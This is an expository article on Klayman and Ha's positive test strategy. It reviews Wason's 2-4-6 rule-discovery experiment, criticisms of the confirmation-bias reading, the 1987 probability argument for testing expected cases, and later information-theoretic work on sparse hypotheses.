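# Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy: when testing the cases you expect to fit is sound

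## Wason's 2-4-6 experiment and the charge of confirmation bias

The positive test strategy is the tendency to test a hypothesis by examining cases that one expects, or already knows, to have the property in question. Someone who suspects that strawberries give her a rash will eat strawberries and wait for a rash. She may also recall earlier rashes and ask whether she had eaten strawberries. She is less likely to check the days when she ate none. The psychologists Klayman and Ha named this tendency in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They argued that it accounts for much of what other psychologists had called confirmation bias, and that under common conditions it is a good way to find out whether a hypothesis is true.

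Confirmation bias is a loose term. According to Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), it usually means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, though some writers extend it to unwillingness to give up a belief. Klayman and Ha's argument is mainly about how people choose tests when seeking evidence. It starts from an experiment that Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, published in 1960.

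### The task and a failed run

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, wanted to know whether intelligent adults look for evidence against their own guesses in a situation that does not resemble science. He tested 29 psychology undergraduates individually, telling each that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and that the rule concerned the relation between the three numbers, not their size. The student had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, or triples, with a reason for each choice. After each triple, Wason said whether it fitted the rule. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

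Wason told students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they got it right, gave up, or reached 45 minutes. They kept a written record of their triples and the answers, so memory had little effect on the outcome. Wason also asked them to use as few triples as possible, which may partly explain why some used so few.

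Earlier studies of concept learning made it easier to notice a wrong guess. In 1956, Bruner, Goodnow and Austin showed people 81 figures that varied in shape, colour, number and borders, and asked them to find the concept by picking figures. A person who settled on "red circles" when the answer was "red figures" could still see red squares and red crosses, which could prompt her to reconsider. Wason's task had no such display, and the supply of number triples is unlimited, so a student can keep producing examples of a wrong rule without ever seeing evidence against it.

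One first-year student, aged 19, first tried 1-3-5, reasoning that you add two to each number to get the next, and was told that it fit the rule. She then tried 16-18-20 to test the theory of "a progression of two" and 99-101-103 to test it on odd numbers, and both fit. She announced that the rule was a progression of adding two, remarking that the numbers could hardly have any other connection, but she was wrong. More triples of the same sort, such as 6-8-10, would not have revealed her mistake, however many she tried, because every triple that goes up in twos also fits the true rule, which was any three increasing numbers.

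Klayman and Ha's terms help show why the task misleads people. The target set (T) contains all the cases that have the property of interest, here every increasing triple. The hypothesized set (H) contains all the cases that fit the tester's current hypothesis, here every triple that increases by 2. In a positive test, the tester checks a case inside H, such as 6-8-10, and predicts that it will have the property. In a negative test, the tester checks a case outside H, such as 2-4-7. Falsification is a result that contradicts the hypothesis. Because Wason made no errors in his answers, one such result was enough to rule out a hypothesis conclusively.

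A positive test falsifies a hypothesis when the answer is no, which requires a triple that belongs to H but not to T. This task has no such triple, because H sits entirely inside T. "Increasing by 2" is sufficient for fitting Wason's rule, but only a negative test can show that it isn't necessary. If the hypothesis were right, the triple 2-4-7 would get a no, so the yes it gets falsifies the hypothesis.

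A negative test does not always refute a wrong hypothesis. The triple 6-4-2 also lies outside H, but it gets the no that the student predicted, so "increasing by 2" survives. Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, make the same comparison between 6-4-2 and 1-7-23 and conclude that understanding the logic of disconfirmation does not guarantee success. Wason himself had recognized that to eliminate a merely sufficient rule, a student needs a triple that breaks it and still gets a yes.

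### What the 29 students did

Of the 29 students, six announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Of the 22, ten were right at their second announcement, three made no further announcement, and nine went on to announce at least one more wrong rule. By the end, 21 of the 29 had found the rule, according to Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Failing to Falsify*. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* reports a similarly low success rate at the first announcement, about 20%, across a series of later experiments.

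For his main measure, Wason checked each reason a student had written against the triple it came with and all later triples, counting how many were incompatible with it and how many were compatible. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the 22 whose first was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had produced no incompatible triples before announcing a rule. The 22 had also tested fewer triples, averaging 3.68 against 8.0 for the successful six. For 18 of the 22, the reason given for the first triple reappeared as at least part of the rule they announced.

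The gap between 1.79 and 0.24 is large, even with only six people on one side, but it is less clear what it measures. One of the six, a 25-year-old third-year student, solved the problem in nine minutes with nine triples. She wrote 8-10-12 for "even numbers increasing in two's", then 2-6-10 for even numbers increasing in fours, then 6-4-2 for even numbers decreasing in twos, and so on until she reached "ascending numbers". Every triple fits the reason beside it, but several clash with reasons she had given earlier, so Wason counted them as eliminating hypotheses. One could equally say that she ran positive tests on a series of different hypotheses. The ratio is good evidence that the successful students tried a wider range of hypotheses, but weaker evidence that they were trying to prove themselves wrong.

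### Popper's advice and Wason's verdict

Wason interpreted the result using the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* had appeared in English the year before. Popper argued that observations can disprove a universal claim but can't prove it. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, since the next one may be black, but a single black swan disproves it. Popper concluded that scientists should focus on trying to falsify their theories and provisionally keep the ones that survive.

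Wason saw the 2-4-6 task as a small scientific investigation. Writing down a triple is an experiment, the yes or no is its result, and announcing a wrong rule is drawing a conclusion from uncontrolled data. By that standard, most of his students did badly. They relied on gathering confirming instances, which Francis Bacon called induction by simple enumeration. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. He attributed this partly to temperament, because people must be disposed to refute their own assertions and able to "tolerate the disenchantment of negative instances".

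Wason considered kinder explanations. Some students might have announced a rule early in order to leave, but they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. They might also have been used to number-series puzzles with one correct continuation, and so assumed that only one rule could fit 2-4-6. Wason allowed that this might explain a first wrong announcement. It could hardly explain why nine students made two or more, since after the first they knew that other rules were possible.

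These nine may have found it easier to ask the experimenter. Wason thought this unlikely, because a falsifying triple is not hard to construct. He probably dismissed it too quickly. Even a student who had found the right rule could never have proved it with triples, because there are infinitely many, and she lost little by announcing her rule and getting a definite verdict. Wason's better reply was that people in real life have no such authority to consult.

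Wason's most striking observation was that three students, told that their rule was wrong, announced the same rule again in different words. One was the 19-year-old. After "adding two" failed, she proposed that the middle number was the average of the outer two, and when that failed, that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. For the triples she was writing, these rules are equivalent. She gave up at 45 minutes. Wason compared the behaviour to magic, in which a spell that fails must have been pronounced wrongly. This is evidence that the students had difficulty giving up a belief, and it would be even if they had chosen their tests faultlessly.

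### Wetherick's objection

The first objection came within two years. N. E. Wetherick, writing in the same journal in 1962, argued that one cannot tell whether a person is trying to confirm or to falsify a hypothesis just by checking whether her triple fits it. One must also know which answer she expects. Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, illustrate the resulting four possibilities with the hypothesis "even numbers ascending in twos":

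| Triple | Kind of test | Answer the tester expects | What the tester is attempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | positive | yes | to confirm |
| 23-25-27 | negative | no | to confirm |
| 24-26-28 | positive | no | to falsify |
| 5-10-15 | negative | yes | to falsify |

The second row shows the problem with counting triples alone. A student who writes 23-25-27 and expects a no has chosen a triple outside her hypothesis, so she appears to be trying to falsify it, as Popper advised. In fact she expects the answer to confirm it. (In Wason's task she would get a yes, which would refute her hypothesis although she wasn't trying to refute it.) Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, complains that later experimenters often recorded only whether a triple fitted the hypothesis and never asked what participants expected, so they may have confused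 confirmation with falsification in many studies.

Under this classification, anyone who sincerely believes her hypothesis counts as confirming, whatever triple she tests. She expects a yes for triples that fit the hypothesis and a no for triples that don't, and would expect otherwise only if she already suspected the hypothesis was false. Her intention is therefore a poor guide to whether she is testing well.

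Wetherick also charged that the task misled people. In their obituary *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003), both former doctoral students of Wason's, describe this as the first of many attacks on his work by defenders of human rationality. The charge has some merit, because when an experimenter chooses 2-4-6 as the example, people naturally suppose that evenness and the steps of two have something to do with the answer.

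Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens, in *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All*, tested this with 58 students at the University of Caen. Half received the standard instructions. The other half got their example from an on-screen machine that seemed to pick numbers at random but was rigged to produce 2-4-6. The first announcement was right for 24% of the standard group and 55% of the machine group. The students in the machine group who solved the problem had also tried more triples per announcement, and more varied ones. A good part of the failure in Wason's experiment seems to come from trusting the experimenter, though 45% of the machine group still got their first announcement wrong when they had no reason to think anybody had picked the example.

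According to Klayman and Ha, who cite his published answer to Wetherick, Wason deliberately made the example a lure so that people who tested only cases that fitted their guess would fail. In 1968 he added that critics had mistaken his aim. He had wanted to see not whether students found the rule but "how they behaved when their hypotheses had been corroborated". In a later version he asked students who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most replied that they would keep producing triples that fitted their hypothesis. Evans and Johnson-Laird count this among the "indubitable signs of irrationality".

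The students' answer is strong evidence that they did not see what was wrong with their tests, and the misleading example 2-4-6 does not obviously excuse it. But whether the answer is foolish depends on the rule. More examples of "increasing by 2" are useless if the true rule is "increasing", and the students could not have known that it was.

Klayman and Ha argued that both sides had confused two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": testing cases that one predicts will lack the property, and testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Popper's advice is about the second, but the experimenters had mostly counted the first. The difference is hard to see in Wason's task, because a student who believes the rule is "increasing by 2" can discover her mistake only by testing a triple that does not increase by 2. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", she could have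 discovered it only by testing a triple that does increase by 2, such as 1-3-5.

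## The 1987 argument: when testing expected cases exposes a wrong hypothesis

Whether a test can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis is wrong, which the tester usually doesn't know. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes television commercials are the way to advertise his products. The hypothesized set H contains all television commercials, and the target set T contains the advertisements that work. The two sets can relate in five ways.

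| How H and T relate | What really works (T) | Can a positive test falsify? | Can a negative test falsify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside T | anything visual | No | Yes: a magazine advertisement works |
| H and T overlap | anything humorous | Yes: a serious television commercial fails | Yes: a funny radio advertisement works |
| H surrounds T | prime-time television only | Yes: a daytime commercial fails | No |
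| H and T are disjoint | radio only | Yes, every time | Yes: a radio advertisement works |
| H and T are identical | television commercials | No | No |

If any visual advertising works, the manufacturer is in the same position as Wason's students. Every television commercial he tries succeeds, and he can discover his mistake only by running an advertisement he expects to fail. If only prime-time television works, advertisements in magazines, on radio and on billboards would keep failing as he predicted, and he would have to run a daytime commercial to find out that his hypothesis is too broad.

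### How likely each test is to falsify

The tester does not know which row of the table applies to her, so Klayman and Ha asked which test is more likely to falsify her hypothesis. Let p(t) be the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property, and p(h) the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let z+ be the chance that a positive test falsifies the hypothesis, and z- the chance that a negative test does.

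She cannot observe z+ or z- without finding errors, and by then she would have changed her hypothesis. But she can work out how they are related. A positive test falsifies unless the case belongs to both sets, so z+ = 1 - p(t and h)/p(h). Every target lies either inside H or outside it, and the share of all cases that are targets outside H is z-(1 - p(h)). Subtracting that from p(t) gives p(t and h), and therefore

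z+ = 1 - p(t)/p(h) + z-(1 - p(h))/p(h).

If the hypothesis is the right size, so that p(h) = p(t), the first two terms cancel and the equation becomes

z+/z- = (1 - p(t))/p(t).

So when fewer than half of all cases have the property, a positive test is more likely than a negative test to falsify a wrong hypothesis that picks out the right number of cases. This advantage grows as the property becomes rarer.

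Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis about risk factors picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. The hypothesis wrongly includes 40 healthy people and misses 40 sick ones. A positive test examines one of the 100 people with the risk factors and falsifies the hypothesis 40% of the time. A negative test examines one of the other 900 and falsifies it only 4.4% of the time, because the same number of mistakes is spread over a group nine times as large. Klayman and Ha compare negative testing here to looking for a needle in a haystack.

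When the property is common, negative tests have the advantage instead. If 800 people have the disease and the hypothesis picks out 800, of whom 760 have it, there are again 40 mistakes of each kind. Positive tests now falsify the hypothesis 5% of the time, and negative tests 20%. Klayman and Ha doubt that people would often set up the problem this way. They suggest that if 80% of a population had a disease, investigators would instead try to explain immunity, which would have a base rate of 20%.

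### Why the strategy fails on 2-4-6

Most triples do not fit Wason's rule, even though it seems very broad. With whole numbers from 1 to 100 there are a million possible triples, and 161,700 of them, about 16%, increase. The target is therefore rare enough to favour positive tests. The assumption about size fails, however. "Increasing by 2" covers only 96 triples, from 1-3-5 to 96-98-100, so the target set is almost 1,700 times as large as the hypothesized set, and it contains all 96. A positive test therefore never falsifies the hypothesis, while a negative test chosen at random does so about 16% of the time.

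Positive tests can still be the better choice when a hypothesis is somewhat too narrow. Suppose the disease affects 100 people, but the hypothesis picks out only 50 people. If 47 of those 50 have the disease, positive tests falsify the hypothesis 6% of the time and negative tests 5.6%. Negative tests become the better choice only if 48 or more have it, so the hypothesis in this example has to be both too narrow and almost free of false positives, as "increasing by 2" is. A hypothesis that is too broad also favours positive tests, provided it covers fewer than half of all cases.

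Wason's task also prevented students from using half of the positive test strategy, which is to examine cases already known to have the property. Klayman and Ha use the term "target test" for a test that starts from a case whose status is already known. A positive target test checks a patient who has the disease for the risk factors, and a negative target test checks a healthy person for them. In the town where 100 people have the disease, 60 of the 100 people with the risk factors have it. The other 40 patients lack the risk factors, so positive target tests falsify the hypothesis 40% of the time. Only 40 of the 900 healthy people have the risk factors, so negative target tests falsify it 4.4% of the time.

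Positive tests and positive target tests complement each other. Positive tests find healthy people with the risk factors, which shows that the factors are not sufficient for the disease, while positive target tests find patients without the risk factors, which shows that they are not necessary. Testing people without the risk factors or people without the disease finds the same errors more slowly. This is true whenever p(h) and p(t) add up to less than 1, even if the hypothesis covers more or fewer people than have the disease.

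If Wason had shown his students increasing triples drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 100, more than 99.9% of the triples would have refuted "increasing by 2". Students in the habit of examining triples known to fit Wason's rule would have found the mistake almost immediately.

### Costly errors and unreliable feedback

A tester may care more about one kind of error than the other. Klayman and Ha's personnel director worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about passing over a good one, so she should check how the people she judged competent turn out. For a dangerous communicable disease, missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person, so doctors should re-examine people they have cleared. The harm from a missed case can justify this negative test even if it seldom finds one.

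Outside the laboratory, feedback also contains errors. A diagnosis may be mistaken, and even the best available rule for predicting schizophrenia will get some people wrong. A single case is then only some evidence for or against a hypothesis. Klayman and Ha therefore ask whether a hypothesis is the best possible rather than whether it is correct. They write e+ for the unavoidable error rate, which is how often a positive test would contradict even the best rule.

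Let P be the tester's belief that her hypothesis is the best possible. Bayes's theorem gives the belief she should have after each result. A contradicting result lowers it to P × e+/z+, and a supporting result raises it to P × (1 - e+)/(1 - z+). Multiplying the size of each change by the chance of the result gives (z+ - e+)P in both cases, so the expected change in belief is

2(z+ - e+)P.

Suppose she starts out 30% confident in her hypothesis, expects 40% of positive tests to contradict it, and thinks 10% would contradict even the best rule. A contradicting result lowers her confidence to 7.5% and a supporting one raises it to 45%, so the expected change is 18 percentage points. If she expects 4.4% of negative tests to contradict her hypothesis, and 1.1% would contradict even the best rule, the expected change is 2 points. She should choose the test whose chance of falsifying her hypothesis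 is furthest above its unavoidable error rate. For rare properties, this will usually be the positive test.

Under this formula, supporting and contradicting results contribute equally to the expected change in belief, and for a long shot, where z+ is above 50%, a supporting result changes belief more. This is in tension with Popper's advice. In their appendix, Klayman and Ha try another measure, based on the logarithm of the odds. With that measure, contradicting results usually contribute more, but the choice between positive and negative tests changes little.

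The value of a contradicting case also depends on how strong the claim is. According to *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science*, contradicting cases are much more informative about claims that something always happens, while supporting cases are much more informative about claims that it sometimes happens. Popper's black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but it also proves that some swans are black, and anyone trying to prove that second claim has to look for a supporting case.

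### Where the habit misleads

Klayman and Ha wanted to use the same habit to explain successes and failures across many tasks, and several of their examples are failures. They write that their main point is not that people are better at testing hypotheses than psychologists had thought, "although that may be so".

One is the four-card problem, also devised by Wason. A participant sees four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break this rule, so she should turn over E and 7. McKenzie reports in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* that fewer than 10% of people typically choose that pair. Most choose E and 4, or E alone.

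In Klayman and Ha's terms, an even number is the target property and a vowel is the condition that is supposed to predict it. Turning over E is a positive test and turning over 4 is a positive target test, so the habit would produce the usual answers. But the rule makes a vowel sufficient for an even number, not necessary, so whatever is behind the 4 is consistent with the rule. Turning over 7 is a negative target test, which the habit leaves out. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and they then check the beer drinkers and the people under 19.

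Some psychologists defend the usual answer, E and 4. As McKenzie recounts, Oaksford and Chater showed in 1994 that these are the most informative cards if the participant treats the four cards as a sample from a larger population in which vowels and even numbers are rare. They later found that people choose the equivalent of the 7 more often when the properties are common, which supports their account. But even numbers aren't rare, so the participant would have to get that assumption from somewhere else. McKenzie accepts that choosing E and 4 is a mistake if the instructions make clear that only the four visible cards matter.

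Snyder and Swann asked participants to find out whether someone was an extrovert, and participants often chose questions such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts answer this in much the same way, because both accept that they might want to, so the question does not separate the two groups. "Do you enjoy parties?" is also a positive test, but it separates them better. Later studies found that people do choose questions that separate the groups when they have the chance, though they still prefer ones to which a yes would support their hypothesis.

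Interviewers may not notice that a question was useless. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, studied interviewers' ability to make sense of almost anything an interviewee says. Participants believed so firmly in interviews that they preferred a random one to none. Even a sensible yes-or-no question has a weakness, since interviewees tend to say yes. Nickerson notes that someone looking for an extrovert may therefore find one whatever the person is like.

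The habit can also distort judgments of cause. If 30% of the patients who took a drug have an allergic reaction, one cannot tell whether the drug is responsible without knowing how common the reaction is among patients who did not take it. *Biased Sampling and Causal Estimation of Health-Related Information* reports an experiment in which participants suspected an invented drug of causing such a reaction. They preferred to check patients who had taken the drug when they could search by drug use, and patients who had the reaction when they could search by reaction. Participants who checked too few of the other patients tended to overestimate the drug's effect.

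Some testers can test only the cases they expect to fit. A university admissions panel, for example, can follow the students it admits but cannot see how the applicants it rejected would have done. To run a negative test, it would have to admit people it considered unsuitable. Klayman and Ha warn that such a panel can make its criteria too strict, because it keeps trying to eliminate the failures it sees without knowing how many good applicants it turns away. They think the restriction matters less if only a minority of applicants could succeed and the panel admits about the right number, since wrong acceptances are then more likely than wrong rejections.

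Dana and colleagues describe how, in 1979, the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had initially rejected largely on impressions from unstructured interviews. This was a negative test, because it tried applicants the school had judged less suitable. By the end of medical school, researchers found no difference between them and their classmates. The 50 had already passed an earlier screening to reach the interview, so the result is evidence against the interviews, not against selection by grades. It also suggests that most of the shortlisted applicants were capable of succeeding. If so, the target (applicants who would succeed) was common, and negative tests were the better way to find the school's mistakes.

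### Are real targets rare and hypotheses the right size?

Klayman and Ha claim that targets are usually rare and give examples such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people. McKenzie adds that people tend to look for explanations of unusual events, such as a plane crash, rather than of normal flights. He and his colleagues also found in experiments that people tend to phrase "if, then" hypotheses in terms of rare events. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) argue that such assumptions about rarity explain why people find some observations more informative than others.

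This is good evidence about how people usually frame hypotheses, but the base rate in a particular case depends on which cases the tester counts. Future doctors are rare among all school-leavers but common among applicants on a medical school's shortlist. As a tester focuses on more promising cases, the base rate rises and the advantage of positive tests shrinks.

The assumption about size has less support. Klayman and Ha consider it reasonable because people would have little faith in a hypothesis they thought greatly overpredicted or underpredicted the property, but they cite no measurements. The assumption is plausible where people know the base rate. A psychiatrist would quickly see that a hypothesis implying schizophrenia in a fifth of the population was too broad. Wason's students had a single example and no idea how many triples fitted the rule, so they had no reason to suspect that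 their guesses were too narrow. The same could happen to anyone who forms a hypothesis from a few similar examples.

Klayman and Ha do not assume that people work out these conditions before choosing a test. They regard the strategy as a default for when people lack specific information or the task is demanding. There is weak evidence that people adjust it. In a study by Trope and Bassok, participants preferred positive questions when testing for an extreme trait, such as being extremely polite, but not for a mild one. Extreme traits probably cover fewer kinds of behaviour, so positive tests should have a larger advantage for them.

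### Biased reading and overconfidence

This mathematics does not cover how people interpret evidence once they have it. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Participants who believed the child came from a wealthy background judged her performance to be above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor background judged it to be below. Neither group had chosen what to look at, so a defence of the positive test strategy cannot justify the difference in their judgments. Klayman and Ha treat how people interpret results as a separate question.

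According to McKenzie, who follows a 1995 paper by Klayman, positive tests do not by themselves make people overconfident. Wason's students went wrong when they did not consider that their tests could not reveal a rule broader than their own. A person who had tried only triples increasing by 2 could reasonably have concluded that such triples fit, and left open whether others did.

McKenzie illustrates a related error with two imaginary creatures, Gloms and Fizos, which are equally common. Ten percent of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. To test the hypothesis that a creature is a Glom, someone asks whether it wears a hula hoop. An answer of no should raise her confidence from 50% to 64%, and an answer of yes should lower it to 17%. When Slowiaczek and colleagues gave people similar figures, their answers were 62% and 27%. Their confidence was about right when the evidence supported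 the hypothesis, but fell too little when the evidence counted against it. The effect of one such question is small. Because 70% of the creatures would answer no, average confidence would end up at about 51.5% instead of staying at 50%.

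## Later mathematical work on hypotheses that cover few cases

Klayman and Ha's formulas deal with one hypothesis at a time. They give the chance that a test will refute the hypothesis and the expected change in belief. But a tester who has refuted "increasing by 2" still does not know the true rule, and she usually wants to find it quickly. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, point out that finding the rule quickly is related to testing a single hypothesis but is a different aim. Later researchers therefore compared tests by how much they reduce uncertainty among several hypotheses, though they still needed some assumption about rarity.

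Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, applied this measure to the four-card problem. In their model, the participant is choosing between the hypothesis that every vowel has an even number on its back and the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated. If both are equally likely, she starts with one bit of uncertainty. Suppose that one card in ten has a vowel and that one consonant card in ten has an even number. If the rule holds, 53% of even numbers have a vowel on the back, and if it doesn't, 10% do, so turning over the 4 helps to separate the hypotheses and gains 0.16 bits on average. Turning over the 7 gains only 0.05 bits, because a vowel there would refute the rule but is unlikely to turn up. Turning over the E gains 0.76 bits, and turning over the K gains nothing. People's choices follow the same order. Across 34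 versions of the task with 845 participants, an average of 89% chose the card corresponding to the E, 62% the 4, 25% the 7 and 16% the K. Oaksford and Chater defend their assumption that both properties are rare by arguing that most words for properties refer to things that are rare in people's surroundings. Laming objected that a correct Bayesian analysis would agree with logic, which Oaksford and Chater disputed in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). The match with people's choices is good evidence that they act as if the properties were rare, but it isn't good evidence that they are right to do so.

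In a 2008 conference paper, Austerweil and Griffiths considered hypotheses that predict exactly one outcome in each situation. For instance, someone who thinks the series 2, 4, 6 goes up in twos predicts that only 8 can come next. Perfors and Navarro report in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* (2009) that Austerweil and Griffiths showed positive tests yield the most information about such hypotheses. These hypotheses cover few cases because each allows only one outcome. If any of a hundred numbers could come next, such a hypothesis covers 1% of the possibilities. Many hypotheses allow more than one outcome, including "increasing by 2" in Wason's task, which fits any number of different triples.

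### Halving the possibilities

Navarro and Perfors model the search for a rule on the game of twenty questions. A learner has N hypotheses, all equally likely. She picks a case, asks whether it fits the rule, and discards every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer. (They leave out target tests.)

Let ny be the number of hypotheses that predict a yes and nn the number that predict a no. The answer will be yes with probability ny/N, leaving ny hypotheses and an uncertainty of log ny. It will be no with probability nn/N, leaving an uncertainty of log nn. The uncertainty she should expect to have left is therefore

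(ny log ny + nn log nn)/N.

The best test is one where exactly half of the hypotheses predict a yes. People use the same principle when they search for a number between 0 and 100 by asking "higher or lower?" and start with 50. Navarro and Perfors also tried rules with exceptions in up to 10% of cases, and the best test still split the hypotheses in half.

A learner who could list all her hypotheses would have no reason to prefer positive tests and should look for a case that half of the hypotheses cover. But people can hold only a few hypotheses in mind, perhaps only one, and the true rule may be one they haven't thought of yet. Navarro and Perfors show that positive tests help such a learner if the hypotheses are sparse, meaning that on average they cover fewer than half of the possible cases. A case picked at random will usually fit too few of the hypotheses. The learner can't count how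 many hypotheses a case fits, but she can raise the number by choosing a case that fits the ones she has in mind.

Suppose there are 32 hypotheses, each covering a tenth of all cases. The learner starts with 5 bits of uncertainty. A random case fits about three hypotheses. A case that fits the hypothesis she has in mind also fits about a tenth of the other 31, so it fits about four in all.

| Case the learner asks about | Hypotheses predicting yes | Expected gain |
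|---|---|---|
| picked at random | about 3 | 0.45 bits |
| fits the one hypothesis in mind | about 4 | 0.54 bits |
| fits all three hypotheses in mind | about 6 | 0.70 bits |
| fits half of all the hypotheses | 16 | 1 bit |

When four of 32 hypotheses predict a yes, a yes eliminates the other 28, whereas a no eliminates only four. A yes can also eliminate hypotheses the learner has never thought of. In Perfors and Navarro's example, someone who asks about the number 12 and hears yes has refuted "Fibonacci numbers". A yes to a positive test, which Wason counted as mere confirmation, can therefore narrow the search far more than a no.

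### What "near-optimal" means

Navarro and Perfors call the positive test strategy near-optimal, but with one hypothesis in mind, a positive test gains barely half as much information as the ideal test, which would use a case that fits exactly half the hypotheses. It gains only about a fifth more than a random test. A learner with three hypotheses in mind does better by testing a case that fits all three, but if the hypotheses are independent, only one case in a thousand does. The ideal test may not even be available, because only about one case in 90 million would fit exactly 16 of the 32 hypotheses.

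The fairer comparison is between positive testing and other strategies available to someone who can consider only a few hypotheses at once. Perfors and Navarro simulated a learner searching among 128 random hypotheses, each covering about a fifth of the cases, with 50 possible queries. The learner could consider seven hypotheses at a time and kept each one until an answer refuted it. Positive tests far outperformed negative tests, but choosing cases that split the seven hypotheses in half did slightly better at finding the rule. A learner who could halve the full set of hypotheses with each test would always have finished in seven tests.

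The best mixed strategy in this simulation starts with positive tests and shifts to splitting as the hypotheses under consideration come to make up most of those not yet ruled out. Navarro and Perfors cite a 1978 experiment by Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney as evidence that people do better when they seek confirmation first and disconfirmation later.

The advantage of positive tests also shrinks as the number of hypotheses grows. With 1,000 hypotheses, each covering a tenth of cases, a random case fits 100 hypotheses on average, and a case chosen to fit the learner's hypothesis fits about 101. The positive test gives roughly 0.003 bits more information. Navarro and Perfors argue that the strategy comes closest to optimal when there are too many plausible rules to hold in mind. On their assumptions, though, a learner with one hypothesis in mind gains very little in that situation by using it to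 choose her tests.

The case for positive tests is stronger if the hypotheses are not equally likely. Suppose the learner gives her current hypothesis a 30% chance of being right and spreads the other 70% over many hypotheses that each cover a tenth of cases. She should expect a yes to 37% of positive tests, which yield 0.95 bits of information on average, but to only 7% of negative tests, which yield 0.37 bits. Someone with good reason to believe her guess therefore learns much more by testing cases that fit it. Navarro and Perfors expect a similar result if learners favour some rules over others, but their paper omits the full analysis.

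### Why good categories tend to be small

Logic doesn't require hypotheses to cover few cases. A set of M objects has 2^M possible categories, and for every small category there is a large one containing everything else, so the average category contains half the objects. Some psychological models put each object in exactly one category, which forces most categories to be small. But Navarro and Perfors point out that psychologists favour such models because they match human categories, so the models can't explain why human categories are small.

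Their own explanation starts from family resemblance, the idea that members of a good category resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. They define a category's goodness as the average similarity between its members minus the average similarity between members and outsiders. This definition favours small categories indirectly, because an average of a few numbers varies more than an average of many.

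Take ten objects. A category of four contains 6 pairs of members, while a category of six contains 15. Each has 24 pairs made up of a member and an outsider. If similarities vary at random, the average of 6 is more likely to be unusually high or low than the average of 15. For a category of m objects out of M, the variance of goodness is proportional to

1/(m(m - 1)) + 1/(2m(M - m)),

which is almost twice as large for the category of four as for the category of six. The best categories are therefore mostly small, and so are the worst. Among the digits, 2, 4 and 6 make a good category and 0, 2 and 7 a bad one, but the seven digits left over in each case make a mediocre one. A learner who remembers only the best categories will mostly remember small ones.

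Real similarities are not random, so Navarro and Perfors checked the prediction on published data, including people's judgments of how similar 15 kinship terms are. They calculated the goodness of all 32,768 possible categories of these terms. About half had a goodness above zero, and these contained 7.58 terms on average, slightly more than half of the 15. The average size fell as the threshold for goodness rose. Data on the digits 0 to 9 and on 16 countries followed the same pattern. A learner who accepts every category that is better than average therefore gets no sparsity, and has to be more selective to get it.

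The derivation assumes only that some things in the world are more alike than others. It is less clear that people's hypotheses are good categories, in the sense of grouping similar things. For example, the triples 1-2-3 and 5-40-97 both fit Wason's rule but have little else in common.

Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, and got 70 different rules. Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer, and the average was 21%. But the most popular rules, "even numbers" and "odd numbers", each cover exactly half. Perfors and Navarro also report an average of 10%, which gives less weight to the rules that more people listed. The experiment supports sparsity for number rules in general, but gives weaker support for the rules that come to mind first. They also cite a study by Mehle, in which people diagnosing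 car faults seemed to prefer sparse hypotheses too, and more so the more they knew about cars.

### Memory, sampling and independence

The learner in this model can hold only a few hypotheses in mind but remembers every answer perfectly. Perfect memory is a reasonable assumption when she writes the answers down, as Wason's students did. Navarro and Perfors conjecture that forgetting answers at random would slow every strategy without changing which is best. But the model also depends on her never returning to a hypothesis that an answer has refuted, and three of Wason's students announced the same rule again in different words after hearing that it was wrong.

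Navarro and Perfors also assume that the hypotheses a person considers are a more or less random sample of the plausible ones. This is probably not true in Wason's task, because the example 2-4-6 leads people to think of narrow rules.

The most problematic assumption is that hypotheses are independent. Navarro and Perfors acknowledge that people can sometimes do better by using connections between hypotheses. For example, players of twenty questions begin with "animal, vegetable or mineral?" because the answer rules out many possibilities at once. Navarro and Perfors argue that Wason's task offers no easy way to do this, so positive tests suit it. But these connections affect how informative a test is even if the learner doesn't use them.

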